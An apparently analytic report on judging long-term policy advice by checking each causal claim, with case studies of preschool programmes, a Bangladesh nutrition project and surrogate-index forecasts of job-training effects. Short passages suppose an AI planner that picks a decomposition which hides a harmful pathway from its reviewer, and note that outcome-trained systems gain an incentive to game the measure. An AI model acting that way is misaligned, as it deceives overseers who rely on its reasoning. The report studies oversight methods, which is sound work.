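# Checking a long-term policy recommendation one causal claim at a time

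## What it means to check a recommendation claim by claim

Checking a recommendation claim by claim is a way to judge advice when its results will come too late to serve as a test. Most policy advice recommends an action because of what it is predicted to lead to. If the predicted result is a few months away, people can wait for it, and over the years they learn whose predictions to trust. But the effects of schooling, pension rules or climate policy take decades. In this report, a planner is any person, computer model or AI system that recommends a policy based on its predicted consequences. A planner may have no track record of predictions that far ahead.

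The proposed remedy is for a reviewer to divide the argument for the policy into separate claims, mostly claims that one thing causes another, and compare each with evidence that exists today. A particular way of dividing the argument is called a decomposition, and the same recommendation can have many. People who evaluate social programmes already work like this with a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how a policy should bring about its result. Engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In AI research, the idea came up as a question about how to train systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, argued that people should supervise a system's reasoning steps and not only its final results, particularly for work such as long-range forecasting and policy, where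 data on outcomes are hard or impossible to get.

### Waiting forty years

Suppose an AI planner advises a city to offer free preschool to every three- and four-year-old because it predicts that the children will earn more and pay more tax forty years later. The obvious test is to open the preschools, wait forty years, and measure the children's earnings and taxes.

Researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, have done roughly that on a small scale. Between 1962 and 1967, they randomly assigned 123 children from poor families to attend either the Perry Preschool or no preschool. *Lifetime Effects* (Schweinhart, Montie and colleagues, 2005) reported on the same people at age 40. According to *Perry Preschool*, a summary by HighScope, the foundation that runs the study, 60% of the preschool group earned $20,000 or more at that age, compared with 40% of the others. HighScope's announcement, *Long-Term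 Study of Adults Who Received High-Quality Early Childhood Care and Education* (2004), put the return to society at more than $16 for each tax dollar.

A city that asked for this evidence in 1967 would have waited until 2004 to get it. The evidence would have covered 123 children born into poverty, with one teacher for every five children and no preschool as the alternative. The planner's proposal covers every child in a city that probably already has other preschools.

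One result would also be weak evidence of how reliable the planner is. Suppose one planner's forecasts come true 90% of the time and another's 60% of the time. A single success is only 1.5 times as likely from the better planner, so a reviewer who began by thinking it equally likely that they were dealing with either one would now put the probability of the better one at 60%. Judging a planner by its record takes many forecasts, and by the time a batch of forty-year forecasts has come due, the AI system that made them will be long out of use.

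Old forecasts are little help. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. The forecasts were often too vague to score, and the information needed to score even a precise one could be hard to find. He thought a series of prospective experiments on many long-range forecasts would be a better design, but each experiment would take at least ten years to report. Forty years is also long enough for a policy to change what people want, which is called a preference shift. If that happens, the policy will have partly shaped the people who judge its outcome.

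### The preschool argument, written out

A causal link is a claim that a change in one thing produces a change in another under stated conditions. A causal chain is the whole set of links that the planner says lead from the policy to the result. The preschool chain has four links, and the planner also relies on other kinds of claims.

| Kind of claim | In the preschool argument |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Free places bring more children into preschool. Preschool leads children to stay longer in education. More education raises earnings. Higher earnings raise tax receipts. |
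| Parameters | Extra children attending per place; extra years of education per child; extra earnings per year of education; extra tax per dollar earned. |
| Assumptions | The city can hire enough good teachers. Effects measured on a few hundred children hold when every child attends. Employers still pay more for education in forty years. The tax code still takes a similar share. The children go on living where the government that paid can tax them. |
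| Composition claim | If all of this holds, the policy produces the predicted tax receipts. |

A reviewer can check some of the mechanisms now, without waiting for the children to turn forty. In *Parents' Earnings and the Returns to Universal Pre-Kindergarten*, Humphries, Neilson and colleagues (2024) used the admissions lotteries of a preschool programme in New Haven, Connecticut, to compare otherwise similar families. Nearly every child who took a place would otherwise have gone to another programme, so the places did not raise enrolment in childcare, but they did raise hours of childcare by 11.3 a week. The first mechanism in the table is therefore false as stated in New Haven. The claim that preschool leads to longer education has more support. In *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023) also used lotteries and found that preschool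 raised both high school graduation and college attendance.

An arrow between two boxes can stand for different mechanisms, each of which needs different conditions. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025), a guide for people who plan and evaluate policies, analyzes a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. For a higher price to cut purchases simply because it is higher, shoppers must notice the rise and dislike it more than they enjoy the drink. These are support factors, conditions that must also be present for a cause to have its effect. But the tax might also work by reminding shoppers of health warnings, in which case they must care about their health, connect the price with the tax and remember what the warnings said. A reviewer checking the claim that "the price rise lowers sales" therefore has to ask how it would do so before looking for evidence.

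Cartwright and colleagues suggest making a page for each link, with columns for eight kinds of fact. The first four are whether the cause occurred, whether the effect occurred, whether the size and timing were right, and whether something else could have produced the effect. The other four concern the setting: the support factors, anything that would block the effect (a "derailer"), the activity by which the cause works, and the laws, institutions and habits that make that activity possible. If the cause never occurred, the link fails, but knowing that it did occur supports the link only weakly. For the preschool planner, good teachers are a support factor for the link from attending preschool to staying in education longer, so a city that cannot hire them should expect less from its preschools than Boston got.

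Assumptions need different treatment because some matter much more than others. If the tax code forty years from now takes 23 cents of each extra dollar instead of the 25 the planner expected, the total shrinks a little. If employers no longer pay educated workers more, the reason for the policy is gone. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the recommendation. Evidence about the present cannot settle the assumption about employers. A reviewer can show that education has paid well for generations, but must still judge whether it will in the 2060s. Part of the forty-year forecast therefore remains, in a single line of the table, after the argument is split up.

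The composition claim is even harder to check because it depends on completeness, which means that the decomposition leaves out no cause or pathway that matters. Every other line in the table points the reviewer to something to look up, but checking completeness means looking for things the planner did not write down.

### What ten probable claims add up to

The four mechanisms, five assumptions and one composition claim are ten statements, each either true or false. Suppose a reviewer checks them all and is 95% sure of each. If the statements are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true wouldn't change the reviewer's confidence in the others, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

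Claims about one policy are seldom independent, and probability theory gives limits that hold whatever the dependence. For n claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ probability that all are true ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

If a recommendation depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because the ten 5% chances of being false then add up. It is 95% if one claim being false means all ten are. If most of the claims came from one study, the probability would be nearer 95%, since a flaw in that study would undermine many of them at once.

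Cartwright and colleagues warn that a theory of change can be no stronger than its weakest link. This sets only an upper limit, and a reviewer who stopped there would give the preschool argument 0.95 when it might deserve 0.50. Writers on safety cases use the stricter rules. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), multiply the probabilities when the claims are independent. Otherwise they add up the doubts, so ten claims at 5% doubt each give 50% doubt about the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both rules on a small part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% sure of its conclusion, they would have had to be about 99.3% sure of each of its seven components, or about 99.5% if there had been ten. They thought such confidence very hard to reach for claims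 about uncertain future outcomes. They also mistakenly list independence among the assumptions behind adding up doubts. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the claims depend on one another.

One of the seven components in that calculation is the claim that the lower claims are together enough to establish the claim above them. Barrett and colleagues call this a side-claim. It is the same as the composition claim, and it counts in the calculation like any other component. So a reviewer who is nearly certain of all four mechanisms and all five assumptions, but only 50% sure that the planner has left nothing out, can be at most 50% sure of the whole recommendation.

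These figures deserve some suspicion. Cartwright and colleagues use words such as "weak" and "strong" instead, because people who assess policies often have no good grounds for a basic probability. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a more modest use for the numbers, which is to enter deliberately exaggerated values and vary them to see which claims change the result most. The 0.60 is the probability that every part of the planner's argument is right, not the probability that preschool is a good policy, since a policy can succeed for reasons its advocate never gave.

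### Errors that multiply and factors that interact

Parameters are more or less accurate, so they need a separate calculation. In the preschool forecast, using invented round numbers, a thousand free places bring in 800 extra children, and each child gets one more year of education. That year adds $4,000 to annual earnings, and the government takes 25 cents of each extra dollar in tax. Multiplying these four numbers gives $800,000 a year in extra tax.

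If each of the four estimates could be off by up to 20%, the true figure could be anywhere from about $328,000 (0.8⁴ = 0.41 times the forecast) to about $1.66 million (1.2⁴ = 2.07 times). If the programme needs $600,000 a year to pay for itself, the preschools could either lose money or make it, even with every estimate within its stated margin. Reaching either extreme requires all four estimates to be off by the full 20% in the same direction. If the errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of the product is about 41%, which is less extreme but still wide. Errors that share a source, such as one unusually good preschool behind several of the estimates, make results near the extremes more likely. If any one estimate is zero, the whole forecast is zero, so replacing the 800 children with New Haven's figure for extra enrolment, which is roughly zero,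 would reduce the forecast to roughly zero.

Multiplying the four numbers also supposes that each stays the same whatever the others are. An interaction breaks that supposition: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Say that better-trained teachers alone raise a child's score by 2 points and smaller classes alone raise it by 3. With x standing for training and y for small classes, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, the score changes by

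2x + 3y + cxy

where c is the interaction. A trial of training alone sets y to 0 and a trial of small classes alone sets x to 0, so in both trials the last term vanishes. The two reforms together might add 5 points, or 12, or take 4 away, and both trials would come out exactly the same.

Ten factors form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, each with its own possible c, and there are also 120 possible three-way interactions. Trying every combination of the ten factors would take 1,024 arrangements, which no city will run. Most of the 45 values of c are probably small, but ten trials that each vary one factor give a reviewer no information about which ones are not.

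In New Haven, the effects varied with neighbourhood income. Humphries and colleagues found approximately no effect on test scores across all the children, but when they split the families into thirds by neighbourhood income, kindergarten scores in the middle third rose by 0.30 standard deviations. Parents' earnings rose a good deal in the upper two thirds and hardly at all in the lowest. A planner who applied the average effect to a city with a different mix of incomes would get the wrong number, even though the average was measured correctly.

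### The case for checking the parts

The individual claims behind a long-term recommendation can still have track records, even when the recommendation as a whole has none. Economists can estimate how much education raises earnings in successive generations. The planner can also forecast outcomes that will be known within a year, such as how many families will apply and how many teachers will take the jobs, and a reviewer can score hundreds of these forecasts. Ought gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of this kind of justified trust. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. The case for such trust is weaker with a city's schools and labour market, because nobody designed them to fit together.

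Checking claim by claim also shows where a recommendation goes wrong. If the predicted tax receipts failed to appear in 2066, nobody could tell from the shortfall whether the preschools were poor, the children had moved away or employers valued education differently. The New Haven lotteries already show, for one city, that the argument fails at enrolment, because most of the children were going to some preschool anyway. A planner who learns this can drop the claim about enrolment and argue from longer hours or better teaching instead, and the reviewer can then check that version.

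Ought also argues that training a system on a measure of results will, as the system becomes more capable, give it an incentive to raise the measure by whatever means are easiest. The true result of a forty-year policy is not available for training, so the measure would have to be an early stand-in, which makes the danger worse. Judging the reasoning behind a recommendation avoids depending on any such measure.

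Some experimental support for this method comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. The step-by-step feedback gave significantly better performance, even when judged by final answers. The researchers could make this comparison because the problems had known answers. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well because valid steps in a proof guarantee the conclusion, whereas causal links guarantee theirs only if the composition claim also holds.

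### What the reviewer may never see

For preschool, the pathways the planner left out are large. The New Haven programme costs $24,200 per child. Humphries and colleagues estimate that $8,800 of this is recovered because children leave other publicly funded programmes. Extra tax on the children's own future earnings, which is the planner's whole case, recovers $440. Extra tax paid by their parents recovers about thirty times as much, which brings the net cost down to about $1,500. The parents' earnings rose by 21.7% (with a standard error of 6.6 points) during the preschool years and stayed up for at least six more years. In their latest summary, Humphries and colleagues put the benefit at $10 for each dollar spent. The planner would have been right to recommend preschool there, and right that it raises tax receipts, even though the argument was wrong from its first causal claim.

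The planner's reasoning has a similar gap when applied to the Perry figures. HighScope reports that extra tax on participants' earnings came to $14,079 per child against a programme cost of $15,166, so on that reasoning the preschool did not quite pay for itself. Savings from reduced crime, which the reasoning leaves out, came to $171,473. In both cities the omitted effect favoured the policy, but it could as easily have counted against it. For example, a city that staffs its new preschools by hiring teachers away from its primary schools might do harm that the table doesn't show.

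A decomposition can also include a step that the real process does not need. Many planners would put test scores between preschool and college as a surrogate, meaning an early measurable outcome used to predict a later one. In Boston, Gray-Lobe and colleagues found that preschool raised college attendance but had no detectable effect on the same children's state test scores. A reviewer who required a gain in test scores would have rejected a policy that raised college attendance.

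These could all be honest mistakes. But an AI planner may also choose the decomposition itself, as Ought expects: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." The planner then decides which claims the reviewer sees and how finely to divide them, and therefore how easily a few false claims overturn the conclusion (the sensitivity of the decomposition). A planner that aims to recommend preschool could offer ten claims that all pass and leave out the primary schools. How well the check works depends largely on whether a reviewer can notice a missing branch in someone else's argument, and whether the composition claim can be tested in less than forty years.

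## A nutrition programme in Bangladesh checked at every step

Evaluators found a missing branch of this kind in the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, but only after it had spent about $66 million. The World Bank financed the project, which ran from 1995 to 2002, through a loan to the government. Its planners modelled it on the Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project, which began in 1980 and had a track record in southern India but not in Bangladesh.

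The evaluators used theory-based impact evaluation, which maps the causal chain from a programme's inputs to its final impact and tests the assumptions underneath (White, *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, 2011). Howard White led the Bangladesh study at the World Bank's evaluation department, which reports directly to the Bank's board. The study came out in 2005 as part of *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, and White and Masset published a journal version, *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, in 2007. The two versions share a lead author and their main findings, so they count as one piece of evidence.

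### What the planners took from Tamil Nadu

In a project in Tamil Nadu, community workers weighed young children, taught mothers to make better use of the food they had, and gave extra food to children who were growing too slowly. A 1994 World Bank study attributed most of an unprecedented fall in malnutrition to the project. The Bangladeshi version hired local mothers with at least eight years of schooling as "community nutrition promoters". These promoters weighed children under two every month, advised mothers, and gave food to malnourished children and pregnant women. The Bangladeshi project began in six subdistricts and had reached 59 of the country's 480 when it closed.

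The design depended on a claim in the Bank's appraisal report that the way families fed young children did at least as much as poverty to cause malnutrition. Ten years earlier, a Bank study of nutrition in Bangladesh had called malnutrition essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), British aid officials wanted a better understanding of malnutrition in Bangladesh before anyone designed a large programme. Bank staff responded with a video, presentations and trips to see the Tamil Nadu project. The charity Save the Children later accused the Bank of working from a blueprint, and the assessment found good reasons to agree. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, lists intensive analysis before the design stage among the reasons the Tamil Nadu project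 did well, but Bangladesh adopted the design without much of that analysis.

The counselling part of the argument has five links:

1. The project aims its advice at the people who decide what children eat.
2. Those people attend.
3. They learn what the promoters teach.
4. They change what they do.
5. The new practices improve nutrition.

The extra food can work only if the right children and women enrol and keep coming, the food adds to their usual meals, and there is enough of it to matter.

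### From advice to practice

The second link was weaker than the attendance figures suggested. Surveys found that over 90% of children came to be weighed at least sometimes and 88% came regularly, which beat the project's target. But the weighing sessions were too chaotic for counselling, which took place in separate meetings. Over a third of the mothers whose children were receiving extra food had neither discussed nutrition with a promoter nor attended a meeting about it.

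For the third and fourth links, the World Bank evaluators used data from the project's final survey, in 2003, to compare what mothers said they knew with what they said they did.

| Advice | Project areas: know / do | Comparison areas: know / do |
|---|---|---|
| Eat more during pregnancy | 92% / 59% | 68% / 29% |
| Rest during pregnancy | 89% / 67% | 58% / 46% |
| Avoid hard work during pregnancy | 94% / 53% | 83% / 44% |
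| Breastfeed as advised | 97% / 63% | 90% / 61% |
| Give the baby colostrum (the first milk) | 97% / 96% | 92% / 92% |

Mothers did learn, so the third link held. The fourth held in part. Women in project areas were twice as likely to eat more during pregnancy, but more than a third of those who knew the advice didn't follow it. Nearly all mothers gave colostrum anyway, so there was little left to gain. Breastfeeding is harder to judge. A separate survey by Save the Children found that 78% of mothers in project areas knew they should feed a young baby only breast milk, but 4% did so. The two surveys must have measured different things. In both, breastfeeding practice was about the same inside and outside the project.

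Poverty, farm work and the number of children a woman cared for explained much of the gap between knowledge and practice. Researchers who interviewed 150 people in four communities found similar reasons. Women said they couldn't afford to eat more, and that their workload and their families' objections kept them from resting.

The fifth link was weak. The evaluators found little evidence that counselling improved children's nutrition. They estimated that the project added little more than 1 kg to pregnant women's weight over six months, which other research suggests would make a baby about 20 grams heavier. A direct estimate of the effect on birth weight was about 80 grams, and 270 grams for the babies of badly nourished mothers. The project had aimed to halve the number of babies born under 2,500 grams, but it did nothing about mothers' weight before pregnancy, which matters more for low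 birth weight than weight gained during pregnancy.

### What happened to the extra food

About 70% of the children who qualified for extra food weren't getting it, and only 26% of those who enrolled stayed for the recommended three months. Over 40% of the enrolled children weren't malnourished. The rules admitted any child whose growth had slowed, which is common in healthy children. Martorell and Shekar reported in 1992 that 37% of a group of well-off American children would have qualified under the Tamil Nadu rules. The promoters also had trouble applying the rules. When the evaluators showed ten promoters four sample growth charts, none recognised the child who was growing adequately.

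Even when food reached the right person, it didn't always add to her diet. She might give it away, which evaluators call leakage, or eat less of something else, which they call substitution. The project intended people to eat the food at its centres, but half the women and a quarter of the children ate it at home. In the Save the Children survey, 32% of women admitted sharing their food. Of those who didn't share, 63% ate no more than usual. So only about a quarter of the women both kept the food and ate more.

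Other figures in the evaluation are more favourable to the project. Among women in project areas, 68% of those who received food and 61% of those who received none ate more during pregnancy, compared with 25% of women in comparison areas. The evaluators thought the extra food might explain why women in project areas ate more, but these figures fit better with the advice being the cause.

Children probably gained more from the food than women did. Evaluators score a child's weight by how many standard deviations it is above or below the average for healthy children of the same age, and count a child below −2 as malnourished. The scores of Bangladeshi children under one typically fall by about 0.5 over three months. The scores of those who received food stayed roughly the same, and severely malnourished children of all ages gained more than the others. But the evaluators had no good comparison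 group. The promoters had picked many of these children because they had just grown slowly, and such children often catch up without help. Researchers at Cambridge who studied the project's registers found no significant weight gain.

### How much difference the project made

The project's own evaluation compared its areas with only two other subdistricts, and another organisation was running nutrition activities in one of them. White's team therefore matched children in the project with similar children in a national survey. At the project's midpoint, children in the project were ahead by just over 0.1 standard deviations. By the end, the difference was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. At best the project cut malnutrition by 5%, although it had promised to cut moderate malnutrition by 25% and severe malnutrition by 40%.

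Even the midpoint result may overstate the project's effect. A survey just before work began found that children's weight for age was already 0.10 standard deviations higher in the areas chosen for the project than elsewhere. Matching removes that difference only to the extent that recorded characteristics, such as parents' schooling and land, explain it.

Other evaluators disagreed about whether the effect was small or nonexistent. Karim and colleagues, who carried out the project's own evaluation, reported a 61% fall in severe malnutrition between 1996 and 2003, but the project areas did significantly better than the comparison areas only at the midpoint. Save the Children found severe malnutrition at 11% inside the project and 12% outside. A study for Bangladesh's planning ministry found 14% in both. The staff responsible for the project had used its monitoring data to rate the outcome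 satisfactory, but the World Bank's later assessment lowered the rating to moderately unsatisfactory.

Children outside the project were improving too. Rice harvests grew quickly in the late 1990s and the real price of rice fell, so families everywhere could eat better. That may be why the project's lead disappeared. The promoters' work may also have got worse over time, but the surveys recorded too little about it for the evaluators to tell.

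### Who decided what the children ate

The project became a standard example through *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Jeremy Hardie and Nancy Cartwright, the philosopher of science who co-wrote the guide to theories of change discussed earlier. They argue that it went wrong at the first link. It taught mothers because they had been the right people to teach in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh husbands usually did the shopping, and a mother-in-law often had a say in who ate what.

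Teaching a mother about nutrition has its own support factors. She must be able to get the right food, decide who eats it and find the time to feed the child. If all of these happen to be present where a programme succeeds, people may not notice that it needed them, and planners who copy it elsewhere won't know to check for them.

This is why Cartwright argues that "it worked there" cannot by itself establish "it will work here". The argument also needs the premises that the programme can play the same causal role in the new place and that its support factors are present there. Even a perfect trial in Tamil Nadu would have supported neither premise. California had similar trouble when it copied Tennessee's smaller classes. Cartwright and Hardie also recommend describing the cause more abstractly. "Teach the mother" describes what the workers did in Tamil Nadu. "Teach whoever controls the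 child's food and has the child's interests at heart" might have held in both places, and planners using that description would have had to find out who that person was.

The World Bank evaluation supports much of this. In Bangladesh's national health survey, only 17% of married women in households headed by men were responsible for daily purchases, as were just 10% of those who lived with their mothers-in-law. Two thirds of all women decided alone what to cook, but only 42% of those living with a mother-in-law did. The appraisal report mentions mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each.

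It is less clear how much this harmed the project. If mothers-in-law were the main obstacle, women who lived with them should have been the least likely to follow the advice they knew. That was true of breastfeeding, but not of resting or giving colostrum. These are weak tests, because none of the three depends on who buys the food. Eating more during pregnancy does, but women who headed their own households were no more likely than others to follow that advice, although the estimate is imprecise. Poor women were clearly less likely to follow it. The World Bank's assessment attributed the difference from Tamil Nadu mainly to badly trained promoters and mothers' lack of money and time. Money is also a support factor that was missing, so Cartwright's general argument holds even if mothers-in-law mattered less than the usual account suggests.

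### What the links showed, and when

Because the evaluators had checked the links in the causal chain, they could say that attendance and teaching had mostly worked and that the project should change whom it taught and whom it fed. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations alone would not have shown where the chain had failed. The project's national successor rewrote the rules for feeding children and tried again to reach men. The evaluators could not say how much each failed link had reduced the effect, since nobody had tried the project with that link fixed.

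Checking only the early links would have been misleading. The first figures showed high attendance and a large fall in severe malnutrition, but they had no comparison group. The Bank took them as a sign of success and decided to take the programme nationwide in 1998, before even the midpoint evaluation was ready. Only the comparison with children outside the project showed that the chain as a whole was achieving very little.

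White's team did all this after the project had closed, but a reviewer could have done some of it in 1995. Kramer had published a review of the causes of low birth weight in 1987, which the assessment cites for the importance of a mother's weight before pregnancy. Martorell and Shekar's warning about the feeding rules was already three years old. A few visits to villages would have shown who did the shopping. Nobody could have checked the rice harvests in advance, and the promoters' trouble with growth charts would have appeared only after some of them had started work. The government had suggested a smaller pilot. The Bank agreed instead to expand in phases and to wait for the midpoint evaluation before starting the third. That phase began in March 1999, the same month the final draft of the evaluation came out.

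## Predicting nine-year effects of job training from early results

The World Bank expanded its Bangladesh project because of early figures that poorly predicted the final result. A planner with a long-term policy has only early figures to go on, and needs a way to estimate later effects from them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this and tests it using nine years of data on participants in a job training programme.

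The method combines two relationships measured on different people. An experiment shows how much a treatment changes some early outcomes, called surrogates, but it is too recent to show the late outcome. A separate set of records shows how the same early outcomes relate to the late outcome, but not who received the treatment.

### Joining the two samples

If the experimenters assigned the treatment at random and the relationships are straight lines, the formula is

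predicted late effect = γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γₖdₖ

Here d₁ is the average difference in the first surrogate between treated and untreated people in the experiment. The coefficient γ₁, which comes from the second sample, is the difference in the late outcome associated with a one-unit difference in the first surrogate when the other surrogates are equal.

Suppose a training programme raises the share of people with a job after 18 months from 40% to 60%, so d is 0.20. In the second sample, 70% of people who had a job at 18 months also have one after nine years, compared with 30% of those who didn't, so γ is 0.40. The predicted effect on nine-year employment is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. More generally, researchers use the second sample to learn how to predict the late outcome from all the early ones. They then calculate this predicted value, called the surrogate index, for everyone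 in the experiment and compare the averages of the two groups.

The method needs three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the treatment had the same prospects beforehand as those who didn't. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy means that if you already know someone's early outcomes and recorded characteristics, learning whether they were treated would not change your prediction of their late outcome. Comparability means that people with the same early outcomes and characteristics have the same late prospects in both samples.

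Surrogacy is a statistical version of completeness. It can fail when the treatment affects the late outcome by a route that the surrogates don't capture. Smaller classes, for example, might raise adult earnings through social skills that tests don't measure. In Boston, an index built only on test scores would have missed preschool's effect on college attendance.

Surrogacy also fails if something unrecorded, such as ability, affects both the early and the late outcome. Suppose two people have jobs after 18 months, but only one needed the programme to find work. The other is probably more able and will probably do better later. Knowing who was in the programme then helps to predict the late outcome, even if the programme has no further effect of its own.

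Using several surrogates reduces both problems. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges its advertisements by clicks. Clicks predict purchases well if past advertisements were informative, but a misleading advertisement can attract many clicks and sell nothing. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reveal much of the difference between informative and misleading advertisements.

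### Why the data cannot confirm surrogacy

No one in either sample has a record of both the treatment and the late outcome, so the data can't be used to check whether the treatment still helps predict that outcome once the surrogates are known. Athey and colleagues show that the assumptions have no testable implications in this setting.

The training example shows how much this leaves uncertain. Suppose half the people in the experiment got the training. Each row below gives possible employment rates after nine years.

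| What the training does | Had a job at 18 months: treated / untreated | Had no job at 18 months: treated / untreated | True late effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only through early jobs | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | +8 points |
| Also helps in some other way | 80% / 55% | 45% / 20% | +32 points |
| Also does harm in some other way | 60% / 85% | 15% / 40% | −16 points |

All three rows would produce the same two samples. In each row, 70% of the people with early jobs and 30% of the others have a job nine years later, and the index predicts an effect of 8 points.

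The paper's bias bounds show how wrong the prediction could be. With a yes-or-no outcome such as employment, the extremes are finite, although in this example they run from −40 to +80 points. With an outcome that has no upper or lower limit, the data rule out nothing. The bounds become useful when a reviewer is willing to put a limit on the gap between treated and untreated people who had the same early outcomes. If that gap is never more than c, the error is at most

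c × average of ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / ρ(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of people treated and ρ(S) is the share treated among people with early outcomes S. (This version leaves out recorded characteristics.) In the example the multiplier is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96. A limit of 5 points puts the true effect between 3.2 and 12.8 points, and the gap would have to reach about 8.3 points before the effect could be zero. A reviewer still can't test surrogacy, but can ask whether a missing pathway that large is plausible.

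### Riverside's results, predicted from three other places

Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. In Riverside, staff encouraged people to take any job, while other sites put more effort into training. Researchers later obtained nine years of quarterly employment and earnings records for four of the sites.

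Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's long-run outcomes and used its 4,405 participants and 1,040 controls as the experimental sample. For the second sample, they pooled 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and hid which of them had been in the programme. They used employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters as surrogates to predict the average effect over all 36 quarters. The trial's estimates of this effect were 6.4 percentage points for employment and $249 a quarter for earnings.

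| Quarters of early data | Employment: average effect so far | Employment: surrogate index | Earnings: average effect so far | Earnings: surrogate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | $354 | $249 |

The programme's effects faded, so a forecast that simply extended the effects of the first six quarters would have been nearly twice the true effect on employment. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. It was also more precise than the trial's own estimate, because it leaves out the ups and downs in people's later careers that are unrelated to their early outcomes. The abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, but the employment figures in the paper's tables (0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the trial)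 imply a reduction of about half.

This is a good result, but the test was easier than "nine years from six quarters" suggests. The 36-quarter average includes the six quarters already observed, which account for about 2.0 of the 6.4 points. Athey and colleagues could also see the actual 36-quarter average when they judged that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, a planner would have had an estimate of 4.2 points and could not have known it was a third too low. The estimates stabilize after about six quarters, but a planner would have to wait longer to see that they had.

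When the index includes all 36 quarters, nothing remains to predict, and Athey and colleagues say the result should equal the trial's. Their tables instead give 5.8 points and $211, and the difference is unexplained. Some part of the calculation other than the prediction must therefore move the estimate by more than the 0.3-point gap at six quarters.

Because they had the hidden data, they could also test the assumptions. With surrogates from a single quarter, treated people in Riverside did 5.2 points better than untreated people with the same early record, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because Riverside residents' employment was 1.1 points lower than that of people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap three times its standard error.

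The prediction could still be accurate despite this because a gap that is the same for everyone shifts the treated and untreated averages equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A gap that grew or shrank with early earnings would not have cancelled. The bounds on the employment effect run from −7.6 to 19.4 points without assuming comparability, and from −18.6 to 12.4 without assuming surrogacy. Both ranges include zero, so the data alone could not have shown at six quarters that the programme would help.

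Athey and colleagues accept that the surrogacy assumption is hard to believe in any single case. They propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched the long-run results of finished trials, so that evaluators of future job programmes could use them.

### Nine trials in development economics

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested an earlier version of the method on nine randomised trials lasting 5 to 20 years, including trials of cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they hid the late outcomes, predicted them from earlier survey rounds and compared the predicted effect with the true one.

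On average, the index underestimated the effect by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly half the average true effect of 0.105. All ten versions of the method tested had average errors in the same direction. This happened even though the second sample was each trial's own control group, which should make comparability much easier to satisfy than in practice.

Their main explanation is that some surrogates are missing. If deworming raises income through both schooling and social and emotional skills, but the surveys record only schooling, the index captures only part of the gain. It underestimates the effect whenever the missing pathways work in the same direction as the recorded ones.

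They also suggest that the prediction step is at fault, because it pulls predicted outcomes towards the average. This is less convincing, because any sensible prediction varies less than the outcome, and that does not bias the average difference between the groups if surrogacy holds.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true benefit. That may work as a rule of thumb across many policies, but it is risky for a single policy. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across cases, and if they followed a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high. In eight of the nine trials, the estimates also tended to be closer to zero than the true effects, so a harmful policy could look less harmful than it is. An estimate based on a surrogate can even have the wrong sign, as happened with some heart-rhythm drugs.

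The standard errors of the predicted effects were on average 52% as large as those calculated from the actual long-run outcomes. This added precision is useful if surrogacy holds, meaning that training affects long-run outcomes only through the early results. If training also works through other pathways, the prediction is biased, and the standard error doesn't account for that bias.

In these trials, checking how well an index predicted late outcomes in the second sample would not have helped a reviewer spot a bad one. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92 and had no clear relation to the error in the estimated effect. An index can predict income very well from things that the treatment never changes.

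The predictions underestimated the effects of complicated programmes by an average of 0.093 standard deviations, compared with 0.016 for simple ones. With only 16 treatments to compare, the difference could be chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because a programme with several parts has more pathways to miss.

### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

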